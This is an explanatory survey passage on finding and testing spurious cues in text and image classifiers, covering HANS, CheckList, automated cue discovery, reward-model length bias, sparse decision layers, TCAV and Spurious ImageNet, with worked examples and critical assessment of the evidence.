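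Adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 100% in every cell of the table. Another experiment left out the passive sentences that were entailments but kept those that were not. BERT then got every example of the omitted kind wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "no entailment".

Later language models improved on these results. In *UNMASK*'s tests, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, correctly classified 81% of the non-entailments in the first row, but only 30% in the second and 41% in the third.

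### Three types of test in CheckList

HANS tests one suspected rule on one task. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and software for writing many tests for any text model. The user starts from a list of capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation and handling names, and tries to write three types of test for each:

- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple sentences with known labels.
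- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the prediction.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the score in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

The second and third types compare predictions before and after an edit, so they also work on unlabelled text. The software can produce many test cases from one template by filling its slots with different words.

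The researchers tested three commercial sentiment services, as they stood in November 2019, and two research models trained on film reviews. The table gives one test of each type and the percentage of cases each model failed.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a negated criticism is not negative | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
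| Invariance: a new place name changes nothing | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional expectation: added criticism does not raise the score | Add "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The invariance test measures reliance on a cue directly. Google's service changed its answer for a fifth of the tweets when only the place name changed, not counting changes in probability of 0.1 or less. A failed minimum functionality test is harder to interpret, because a model that mishandles "not poor" may have been misled by the word "poor" or by something else.

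An ordinary test score can hide a classifier's failures on negation. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the negated sentences in its standard validation set, but it failed 84.8% of simple cases in which the negation came at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 18 people to test a model that detects duplicate questions, giving each person two hours. Those without CheckList found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth investigating. Those with the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from prompting people to think about more kinds of failure, although each group had only six people.

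### Proposing and screening cues automatically

With CheckList, a person still has to think of each test. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, uses language models to suggest the cues. In its main experiment, GPT-4o processed 5,000 MNLI pairs in batches, without their labels, and suggested surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one returns true when the premise and hypothesis share more than two words.

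This produced 625 suggestions. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code and sent faulty lines back for rewriting. The software then removed faulty patterns and merged near-duplicates, which left 172.

The software then used the *odds ratio* to measure how strongly each pattern was associated with each label. If half the pairs with a pattern are contradictions, their odds of contradiction are 1 to 1. If a quarter of the pairs without it are contradictions, their odds are 1 to 3, so the odds ratio is 3. A pattern had to reach an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and be statistically significant in one part of the data, then again in a separate part. The software removed patterns that overlapped heavily and kept the ten highest-scoring ones that remained.

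After examining the data, the procedure screens the trained classifier using examples that contain the cue but have a different true label from the one usually associated with it. If the classifier relies on the cue, it should wrongly predict the associated label more often on these counter-examples than on controls without the cue.

Suppose the cue is word overlap and the associated label is entailment. The classifier predicts "entailment" for 60 of 100 counter-examples with high overlap and for 40 of 100 controls with low overlap. The test statistic is

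z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and r is the rate in both groups combined. Here r = 0.5, so

z = 0.20 / √(0.25 × 0.02) ≈ 2.8

If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in this direction would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. This is below the 1% threshold, so the cue passes.

A classifier can pass this test without using overlap, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose it looks only at the length of the hypothesis, predicting "entailment" for 70% of short ones and 30% of long ones. If 75 of the 100 high-overlap pairs have short hypotheses, it will predict "entailment" for about 60 of them (0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 25). If only 25 of the 100 low-overlap pairs have short hypotheses, it will predict "entailment" for about 40. The result is the same as before, but reducing the overlap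 without changing the length would not change any prediction.

In the experiment, all ten patterns passed the screening for both BERT and RoBERTa, so this step ruled nothing out.

### Confirming cues with edits

To test whether a cue causes the classifier's predictions, the software has GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the cue while keeping the true label. Code checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the new pair without seeing the original. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The software then measures how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue falls. It counts a cue as confirmed if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and is statistically significant at the 1% level.

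These edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table lists five of these cues with their average drops for BERT.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both |
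| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none", in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

Reducing the overlap lowered BERT's probability for "entailment" (first row), which is evidence that HANS could not provide. The drop in the last row is almost as large as the one for negation words, but it comes from only 27 edited pairs. With so few pairs, the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so BERT may well use the cue in that row.

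The edits can also introduce error by changing an example's true label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the label. For inference pairs, the figure was 45 of 50, and most of the failures were slight shifts towards "neutral". Such shifts could make a classifier seem to rely on a cue when it doesn't. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a sound classifier lowered its probability for "contradiction" by 80 percentage points each time, the average drop would be 8 points. The real error is probably smaller, since the five failures were borderline.

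RoBERTa is a useful control because it received the same edits. For the three contradiction cues confirmed only for BERT, RoBERTa's average drop was below 3 points. If the edits had made many of the true labels incorrect, RoBERTa's predictions should have changed too. BERT's drops of 7 to 10 points on these cues are therefore good evidence that BERT relied on something the edits removed.

It is harder to tell which cue was responsible, because the software removes all the cues in an example together. The drop can therefore overstate the effect of any one cue. The edits can also miss part of a cue. In a published example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The code counted the negation as removed because "cannot" was not on its list. If BERT treats "cannot" like "not", this edit understates BERT's reliance on negation.

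Ten cues also passed the statistical stage for each of two sets of film reviews. Most of these cues were ordinary words of praise or criticism. The software had enough examples to test 13 of the 20 cues by editing reviews, and it confirmed none. The classifier may still use such words, since the rest of each edited review expressed the same opinion.

For a classifier of toxic online comments, the edits confirmed all ten cues, including identity words. Removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest drop, about 67 points for BERT. *UNMASK* calls this cue spurious, but many builders would want a toxicity classifier to use it.

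Because every cue has to be a line of code, the system can't find shortcuts based on topic or a general style of writing.

### Moderation filters and reward models

Many newer text classifiers use large language models, including moderation filters, which decide whether a message to or from a chatbot is harmful. A filter can learn to block any message that mentions "chlorine gas", including a safety question from someone with a swimming pool. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter trained on pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that share a topic and much of their vocabulary. It claims that the filter can then use only intent to tell them apart. But the harmless prompt needs words to express its purpose, and the filter could learn those words as a new cue, much as BERT seems to have done with passive sentences. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests nine filters for a different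 cue by inserting cautious-sounding sentences into harmful answers and counting how often this makes a filter label them harmless.

Reward models score a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Given two answers with scores r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the chance that the first is better is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so a reward model also works as a classifier that picks the better of two answers. If it favours long answers, training can make the chatbot wordy.

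*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) measures this preference by fitting

ln[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ · d

where d is the difference in length between the two texts, in tokens (words or pieces of words). On a dataset of utilitarian judgements, every reward model it analysed favoured the longer text, with β₁ between 0.07 and 0.14. At those values, ten extra tokens multiply the odds of preferring a text by between 2 and 4. Yet the models' estimated accuracy on texts of equal length was within 0.03 of their ordinary accuracy. This can happen if the longer text is right about as often as it is wrong, because the preference then helps as often as it hurts. The test score would barely reveal it.

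This is a correlation across existing texts, and longer texts may differ in other ways, so edited answers give better evidence. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses maths answers, which a language model can make much longer without making them wrong. By its standard, a reward model may respond to length, but extra words should never make it prefer a wrong answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrites answers to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, while keeping the length about the same. It then compares the model's preferences with people's to distinguish a preference that people share from the model's over-reliance on the feature.

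Like HANS, other benchmarks choose cases where relying on the cue gives the wrong answer. RM-Bench-Hard, which *BiasReducer* (2026) uses, pairs a better answer in a plainer style with a worse one in a more elaborate style. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for less obvious cues in 50 pairs scored by one reward model and proposed six, including prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

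*UNMASK* also searched RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. Among the safety questions, the odds of an answer being preferred were 25.5 times as high if it contained an apology. In another part of the benchmark, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected. The paper describes such patterns as known biases of reward models, but it did not test a reward model for them, so they are only possible biases.

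People sometimes want a reward model to use length, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods for reducing a reward model's preference for length. Both methods weakened the link between length and score, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

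## Sparse decision layers that people can read

A builder has to think of a cue before testing it. They can look for candidates in the decision layer, but in ResNet-50 this layer uses all 2,048 deep features for every class, which is too many to examine. Wong and colleagues freeze the feature extractor and fit a new decision layer that gives most deep features a weight of zero, so a person has only a few to examine for each class.

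### Fitting the layer

The software first runs the training examples through the frozen network and rescales each deep feature to mean zero and variance one, which makes the weights comparable. It then looks for the weights w that minimise

average loss + λ · [ α · Σ|w| + (1 − α) · ½ · Σw² ]

The part in square brackets is the *elastic net* penalty. λ sets its strength, and α, usually 0.99, sets the mix of its two terms.

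The absolute-value term produces the zeros. Suppose the best value for one weight w is 0.5 without a penalty, and the loss grows as ½(w − 0.5)². Adding 0.2·|w| moves the best value to 0.3. Adding 0.6·|w| moves it to exactly zero, because any nonzero weight would now increase the penalty by more than it reduces the loss. A squared penalty of the same strength, ½·0.6·w², would only shrink the weight to 0.31.

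The squared term encourages correlated deep features to enter the layer together. If two features are identical, the absolute-value term gives weights of 1 and 1 the same penalty as weights of 2 and 0, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The squared term penalizes the even split less.

The software fits a series of layers called a *regularisation path*. It starts with λ so high that every weight is zero, then lowers it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, using each solution as the starting point for the next fit. The features that improve accuracy most tend to get nonzero weights early. Wong and colleagues suggest that this order may also indicate how useful each feature is to the standard network.

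The builder then picks one layer from the path. Wong and colleagues held back a tenth of the training data and chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on that tenth was within 5% of the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative, and a builder who needs more accuracy can choose a denser layer.

### Why it needed a new solver

Statisticians have used the elastic net for years, but on much smaller problems. The standard program, glmnet, adjusts one weight at a time, so it can't spread the work across a graphics processor. The usual optimisers for neural networks can do this, but they handle the elastic net's absolute-value term poorly because its slope jumps at zero.

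The new solver, glm-saga, computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples and uses stored results from earlier batches to reduce the noise. After each step, it shrinks every weight:

new w = sign(w) · max(0, |w| − a) / (1 + b)

Here a is the step size times λα, and b is the step size times λ(1 − α). If a is 0.1 and b is negligible, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a weight of 0.05 becomes exactly zero.

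Storing a full gradient for each ImageNet image would take about two million numbers. In a linear layer, the gradient is the prediction error for each class multiplied by the deep features, so the solver stores only the 1,000 errors per image.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with 2,048 deep features, glmnet took 2 minutes on 1,000 training examples, while glm-saga took 9. On 50,000 examples, glmnet took nearly 13 hours and glm-saga took 33 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours glm-saga, because it ran on a graphics card and glmnet ran on an ordinary processor. Computing a full path for ImageNet took glm-saga about six hours. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry's solver is also available as a separate package, *glm_saga*, which several later classifiers use.

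### The cost in accuracy

On ImageNet, the sparse layer used roughly 20 to 30 deep features per class and scored 72.24%, compared with 74.03% for the dense layer. Wong and colleagues also tested each layer using only the *k* features with the largest weights for each class.

| Classifier | k | Dense layer, all features | Dense layer, top k | Sparse layer, all features | Sparse layer, top k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
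| ImageNet photographs | 10 | 74.03% | 58.46% | 72.24% | 69.78% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 10 | 61.23% | 28.99% | 59.99% | 45.82% |
| Ten kinds of place | 10 | 83.30% | 83.60% | 77.40% | 77.40% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5 | 91.51% | 53.10% | 90.37% | 90.37% |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.33% | 55.35% | 82.47% | 82.33% |

Someone who reads only the ten largest weights in the dense ImageNet layer would miss much of what the layer uses. Without those ten features, its accuracy was still 55.22%, almost as high as with the ten alone. The sparse layer's accuracy was only 10.84% without its top ten, so those features account for most of its accuracy.

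The text results need more careful interpretation. The test sets for comments had equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%, and several of the shortened dense layers scored exactly 50%. Removing most of the features may have pushed every score to the same side of the threshold, even if the remaining features still carried useful information.

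A short list of features isn't always enough for a sparse layer either. The sparse layer for severely toxic comments scored 67.57% with all its features but 50% with only the top five. For images of places, the dense layer's top ten features were already enough, and the sparse layer was almost six percentage points less accurate.

Wong and colleagues report that sparse layers can classify toxic comments more accurately than dense ones. Of the sparse layers they selected for six kinds of toxicity in Toxic-BERT, only the one for insults was more accurate than its dense counterpart (77.1% versus 72.7%).

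### Can people predict what the classifier will choose?

To test whether the sparse layer is easier to understand, Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers five deep features that a layer used for an unnamed ImageNet class. For each feature, workers saw its weight and a *feature visualisation*, a synthetic picture that activates the feature strongly. They chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The right answer was the photograph that the classifier rated most likely to belong to the class, whether or not it did.

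Workers chose correctly in 63.0% of tasks for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense layer; guessing would give 33.3%. Each layer had 1,000 tasks covering 100 classes. With the sparse layer, workers still chose the correct photograph 57.3% of the time when it showed an object from another class, so they could predict some of the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

The study supports the claim that a few features summarise a sparse layer better than they summarise a dense one. It doesn't show that the individual features are easier to recognise. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so five were a substantial sample. In the dense layer, the researchers drew five from all features whose weight was at least 5% of the largest, so those five probably made up a much smaller share of what determined the score.

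The photographs were also well separated in the classifier's ranking. One came from the top 0.01% of test images for the class, one from between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one from between the 90th and 95th. People might do worse at predicting close decisions, which are often the ones a builder needs to understand.

### A toxicity classifier that learned the opposite bias

Wong and colleagues used the method on two classifiers of toxic comments. One, Toxic-BERT, was already known to treat mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. The other, which they call Debiased-BERT, came from an effort to correct this bias.

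LIME scored each word's effect on a deep feature's activation to show what the feature responded to. A word cloud for each feature showed the 30 words with the highest average scores over the validation sentences. In the sparse version of Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that counted towards toxicity. In the dense version, they made up 7.5% of the words for the ten features with the largest weights, so the model's known bias was harder to see.

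For Debiased-BERT, identity words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted *against* toxicity, and they no longer appeared prominently as evidence of toxicity. This led the researchers to add "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse model had labelled correctly. The label changed to non-toxic for 74.4% of them.

The standard model labelled 62.2% of the same sentences non-toxic after the word was added. This is good evidence that the problem also affects the standard model, but 62.2% is an upper limit on the share of labels the word changed. The researchers had chosen sentences that the sparse model got right, so the standard model may have labelled some of them non-toxic before the word was added.

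The flip rates are also a poor measure of the size of the effect. In the three published examples, the toxicity score was 0.51 or 0.52 before the edit and between 0.45 and 0.49 after it, with a threshold of 0.5. A small change is enough to flip a sentence that starts so close to the threshold. The study reports no control with a neutral word. If adding "chemistry" flipped 50% of the sentences, most of the effect would come from adding any neutral word to a short insult.

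The experiment can't show that the debiasing caused the reversal, because the two classifiers differ in other ways. In the code for *Improving Deep Network Debuggability via Sparse Decision Layers* (Wong, Santurkar and Madry, 2021), "Debiased-BERT" is a RoBERTa model. According to the model's documentation (Hanu, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*), it was trained on Civil Comments, whereas Toxic-BERT was trained on Wikipedia comments. The reversal may have occurred because identity words appeared in different kinds of comment in the two collections.

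Hanu also lists the identities mentioned in a comment, such as Christian, Jewish and Muslim, among the training labels. A network trained with such labels would probably have deep features for identity words even if they had no effect on its toxicity score, so the word clouds alone would be weak evidence of bias. The evidence connecting those features to the toxicity label comes from the decision layer's weights and the edited sentences.

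### Spurious patterns in photographs

Photographs have no words to count, so Wong and colleagues asked people to describe the patterns they saw. They looked for deep features that a standard ResNet-50 used for two classes. For each feature, crowd workers saw the three photographs from each class that activated it most. The workers said whether all six photographs shared a pattern, described any shared pattern, and judged whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings.

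Comparing images from two classes helps to isolate the pattern that a feature responds to. Three photographs of baseball players that activate a feature might share a uniform, a bat, grass and a fence. If photographs from an unrelated class also activate it and share only the fence with them, the feature is most likely responding to the fence.

Workers found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one, and judged a smaller fraction of the patterns spurious. The researchers then edited photographs to test some of the spurious patterns. Adding a chain-link fence could make the sparse classifier predict "ballplayer", and adding water could make it predict "snorkel". Such edits changed the sparse classifier's predictions consistently, but the dense classifier's only sometimes.

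Wong and colleagues also used deep features to choose word edits for a film-review classifier. They replaced a positive word with one that pushed the same feature the other way, such as "likable" with "irritating". This reversed the sparse classifier's prediction 73.1% of the time and the dense classifier's 52.2%. The difference shows that a feature chosen from the sparse layer is more likely to decide the prediction than one chosen from the dense layer. These edits don't reveal a shortcut, because changing "likable" to "irritating" should change the sentiment.

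### Errors that depend on one deep feature

When a classifier chooses the wrong class p instead of the right class l, the decision layer shows how much each deep feature contributed to the error:

γ_i = (w_pi − w_li) · h_i(x)

Suppose a photograph of a pier scores 4.0 for "pier" and 4.5 for "suspension bridge". A feature that responds to cables adds 0.3 to the first score and 1.2 to the second, so its γ is 0.9. Setting the feature to zero leaves 3.7 for "pier" and 3.3 for "suspension bridge", which corrects the error as long as no third class scores higher.

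Wong and colleagues found that setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse classifier's errors on ImageNet. For the adversarially trained network they used in a follow-up study, the share was 26%, or 5,673 images.

In the follow-up, crowd workers saw some of these images with unlabelled visualisations of two features, one for the right class and one for the wrong class. They said the feature behind the error matched the image in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. In 60.1% of cases, they thought the feature behind the error matched better than the top feature for the right class. Many of these errors therefore had a visible cause in the image.

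This can help diagnose errors, since a builder needs to know the right label to choose which feature to remove. Removing the cable feature from every image would probably make the classifier worse at recognising bridges. The 30% figure also partly reflects how close many wrong decisions are, because a narrow lead can disappear when almost any large contribution is removed. Counting how many *correct* predictions change when their largest contribution is removed would help separate these explanations.

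The sparse layer can also help explain why a classifier confuses two classes. Wong and colleagues found that classifiers confused two classes more often when the classes shared more deep features. Piers and suspension bridges were one such pair. The classifier's developer could start by inspecting the features they share.

### What the refitted layer says about the original

The sparse and dense classifiers use the same deep features but weight them differently. A builder who plans to use the sparse classifier can read its decision layer directly, but one who keeps the dense classifier needs evidence that findings from the sparse one also apply to it.

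Suppose one deep feature responds to green colour and another to grassy texture, and they almost always occur together. The dense layer gives each a weight of 1 for "cow". The sparse layer may give texture a weight of nearly 2 and colour a weight of zero, because colour adds little once texture is included. With α at 0.99, the squared term does little to prevent this. The builder would conclude that green colour doesn't matter, although painting the grass brown could still lower the original classifier's score for "cow".

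The sparse layer may also make the opposite error and give a large weight to a feature that the dense layer hardly uses, because it has to make up for features with a weight of zero.

Classifiers with similar accuracy can still differ in these ways. The two ImageNet classifiers are 72.24% and 74.03% accurate, so they must disagree on at least 1.8% of the test images and could disagree on as many as 54%. A builder can measure the actual rate by comparing their predictions.

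The edited inputs are better evidence, and they suggest that findings from the sparse layers apply only partly to the dense classifiers. The added word, the fence and water, and the sentiment edits affected the dense classifiers less often or less consistently than the sparse ones. A pattern found in the sparse layer is therefore a hypothesis to test on the original dense classifier.

In the published code, "dense" refers to the last and least penalised layer on the regularisation path. Comparisons that use that layer's weights are therefore between two refitted layers, neither of which is necessarily the one the network learned in its original training.

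### Readable weights and unclear features

Feature visualisations of ordinary image networks are often hard to interpret, possibly because those networks use patterns that people can't recognise. Wong and colleagues therefore used adversarially trained networks for the visualisations in their main paper and for both studies in which workers matched visualisations to photographs. The sparse classifier in those studies scored 57.65% on ImageNet, compared with 72.24% for the one built on an ordinary network. The studies don't show that people could also read the features of the more accurate network. The study of spurious patterns avoided this problem by using real photographs and an ordinary ResNet-50.

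Sparsity also doesn't make a deep feature respond to only one thing. The extractor is frozen, so a penalty on the decision layer's weights can't change what the features detect. A feature that responds to both chain-link fences and striped shirts still responds to both after the refit. If the photographs that activate it most all show fences, a person might name it "fence" and not expect it to respond to a striped shirt.

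### Later classifiers with sparse layers

Several later methods change the features to suit the sparse layer. *Take 5* (2023) uses glm-saga on a selected set of more varied features, then continues training the extractor to adapt the features to the new layer. It notes that Wong and colleagues kept the features fixed because they wanted to understand an existing network. The adapted classifier may be easier to read, but it is no longer the same network as the original.

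*QPM* (2025) simplifies the decision layer further. Every weight is 0 or 1, and each class typically uses five features, so a class score is the sum of five activations. An optimisation program selects the features and assigns them to classes, and more training then adapts the extractor to that assignment. There are fewer features than classes, so classes share them. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies this design to a visual foundation model, a large network trained for general use.

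The limit of five comes from research on how many concepts people can comfortably keep in mind. *MonoQPM* (2026) builds on QPM and aims to split its features into separate concepts. Limiting the number of features does not guarantee this separation.

*Concept bottleneck models* first score an image for named concepts, such as "hooves" or "striped coat", and then use a linear layer to turn those scores into a class. Many use the 2021 solver to fit this layer. *Show and Tell* (2025) uses it in a model that also maps where each concept appears in the image. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) sets α to 0.99 and adjusts λ to reach a chosen level of sparsity. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists the same solver for several of the models it examines.

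*Clarity* (2026) studies models that choose a small set of concepts separately for each image. This gives a short explanation of each prediction, but a builder can no longer read one fixed list of concepts for each class.

A named concept can still carry other information. For example, a "hooves" unit might output 0.9 for hooves on grass and 0.8 for hooves on sand. Both values mean that hooves are present, but the decision layer can use the difference to detect the background. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that ordinary concept bottleneck models have no mechanism to prevent this. Its remedy adds a training objective based on the condition

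I(Z; X | C) = 0

where Z is the unit's output, X is the image and C is the true value of the concept. The condition means that once the concept's value is known, the unit's output says nothing more about the image. In the example, the unit would have to respond to hooves in the same way on grass and on sand.

*AnyBottle* (2026) is closer to the original aim of explaining an existing network. It takes concepts from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a list of numbers, most of them zero, and keeps only the concepts needed to match the behaviour of a "teacher" classifier. But a small set of concepts can reproduce the teacher's predictions even if the teacher uses different ones.

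## Concepts and learned features inside the network

A concept bottleneck model has a separate unit for each concept. An ordinary classifier has no unit reserved for grass, but a hidden layer may represent grass through the combined activations of many units. For each picture, the activations of a layer with *m* units are the coordinates of a point in *m*-dimensional space. If pictures with grass tend to land in one part of that space and other pictures elsewhere, the direction from the other pictures to those with grass represents grass.

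### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how a class score responds to movement in such a direction. It works as follows:

1. The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as grass, and a set of random pictures.
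2. The software runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one hidden layer.
3. It fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The *concept activation vector* v has length one, is at right angles to the boundary and points towards the concept pictures.
4. For each picture x of a class, the software computes how fast the class score h would rise if the layer's activations a(x) moved slightly along v.
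5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which that rate is above zero.

The rate in step 4 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Suppose the layer has two units with activations u₁ and u₂. The grass pictures centre on (3, 4), the random ones on (0, 0), and the separator gives v = (0.6, 0.8). If the "cow" score is

h = 2u₁ − ½u₂²

then its gradient is (2, −u₂), so S = 1.2 − 0.8u₂. For a cow picture with u₂ = 1, S is 0.4, and for one with u₂ = 2 it is −0.4. If u₂ is below 1.5 in 70 of 100 cow pictures, the TCAV score is 0.7.

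The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect. It is 1 whether S is 0.001 or 10 for every picture. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which studies attacks on the method, uses a version that averages S itself. In the last hidden layer, the ordinary score for each vector can only be 0 or 1, because the decision layer is linear and S is therefore the same for every picture.

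Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues refit the vector many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test removed a result that linked dots to zebras.

The remaining results for two standard networks linked stripes to "zebra" and red to "fire engine", but also women to "apron". Thirty pictures of each concept were enough to identify arms as more important to "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested.

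To check the method, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were more reliable in some training sets than in others. Accuracy on pictures without captions approximately measured how much each network relied on the picture itself. TCAV scores followed this measure closely for cabs and cucumbers. When 50 people judged from attribution maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

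Researchers also applied TCAV to a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The classifier often gave grade 2 to eyes that doctors had graded 1. A kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, which suggested a possible cause of the errors. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

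### Concepts that the network represents but does not use

The hair classifiers in the OSCAR study showed that a concept can be easy to decode from a network's activations whether or not the network relies heavily on it. Suppose only u₂ responds to grass, so v = (0, 1), and the "cow" score is 2u₁. The separator may identify grass perfectly, but the gradient is (2, 0), so S is zero for every picture.

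TCAV can also report an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose most of the user's grass pictures contain cows. The cows raise u₁ by 3 and the grass raises u₂ by 4, which gives v = (0.6, 0.8). If the "cow" score is 2u₁, S is 1.2 for every picture and the TCAV score is 1, although grass doesn't affect the "cow" score. Changing the random pictures 500 times doesn't help, because the grass pictures stay the same.

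Cows on sand would be a better comparison set. Both sets would then contain cows, so the separator would point along u₂ alone and S would fall to zero. Kim and colleagues describe such *relative* concept vectors, which separate one concept from another instead of from random pictures.

A classifier can also make little use of the intended feature. *HSFM* (2026) builds on the idea that failures under spurious correlations often come from the decision rule fitted to the deep features, not from a lack of useful information in them. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) cites several studies in which fitting a new linear layer on a fixed representation was enough to address the problem. It proposes centring the deep features, scaling them to equal variance and removing the correlations between them before fitting that layer.

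### Searching every ImageNet class

With TCAV, the user has to think of the concept. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes without a list of suspected features. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and, unlike Wong and colleagues, did not refit its decision layer.

For one class, the software multiplies each deep feature by its weight in the decision layer. The resulting list of contributions, ψ(x), adds up to the class score apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds the directions v_l in which ψ varies most among the class's training pictures. If ψ̄ is the average list, component l contributes

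α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) · [(ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v_l]

to the score, and the α's of all components add up to the picture's score minus the class average.

Suppose two deep features contribute 3 and 2 points to an average "hummingbird" picture. In a picture with a bird feeder, they contribute 4.2 and 3.6, so they exceed the average by 1.2 and 1.6. If one component has v = (0.6, 0.8), the part in square brackets is 2 and the entries of v sum to 1.4, so α is 2.8. This equals 1.2 + 1.6, so the component accounts for the picture's whole lead over the average.

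Two thousand components per class would be too many to inspect. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, the software started from a plain grey picture and altered it to maximize α. It then kept the ten components whose synthetic pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class.

A researcher looked at these pictures, Grad-CAM maps, and the five training pictures with the highest α. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the synthetic picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training pictures all showed the same thing, and the maps mostly missed the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the 337 marked components, 322 remained, in 233 classes.

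An earlier search, which produced the Salient ImageNet dataset, examined the five most important individual deep features for each class. It reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but it used a looser standard and missed the hummingbird's feeder. Individual deep features often picked out similar groups of pictures, whereas principal components are orthogonal and tend to pick out different groups.

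### Photographs without the class object

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature *harmful* if it can trigger the class when the class object is absent. To test this, they ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages by α and examined high-ranking ones that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept those without the class object that three ordinary networks also assigned to the class.

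The networks labelled feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car", eucalyptus leaves "koala" and fountains with a water jet "fireboat". Some of the feeder pictures showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. The pictures were real photographs, so rough edges and blanked-out regions could not have caused the errors.

The photographs show that the networks can predict a class when its object is absent, but they do not isolate the feature that causes the prediction. Many of the "hummingbird" photographs from OpenImages showed red flowers instead of feeders. The component therefore responded to more than its name suggests, perhaps because the feeders have parts that imitate flowers. The search also can't show how often the networks misclassify a typical feeder photograph, because the researchers selected photographs that the networks got wrong.

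They used a similar procedure to build a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature without the class object, and at least two of four networks had to assign it to the class.

The *spurious score* is the chance, averaged over the 100 classes, that a classifier gives a higher class probability to a random test image of the class than to a random image with only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1. The table also gives results for SpuFix, a correction the researchers designed.

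| Classifier | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious score | Score with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used for the search | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
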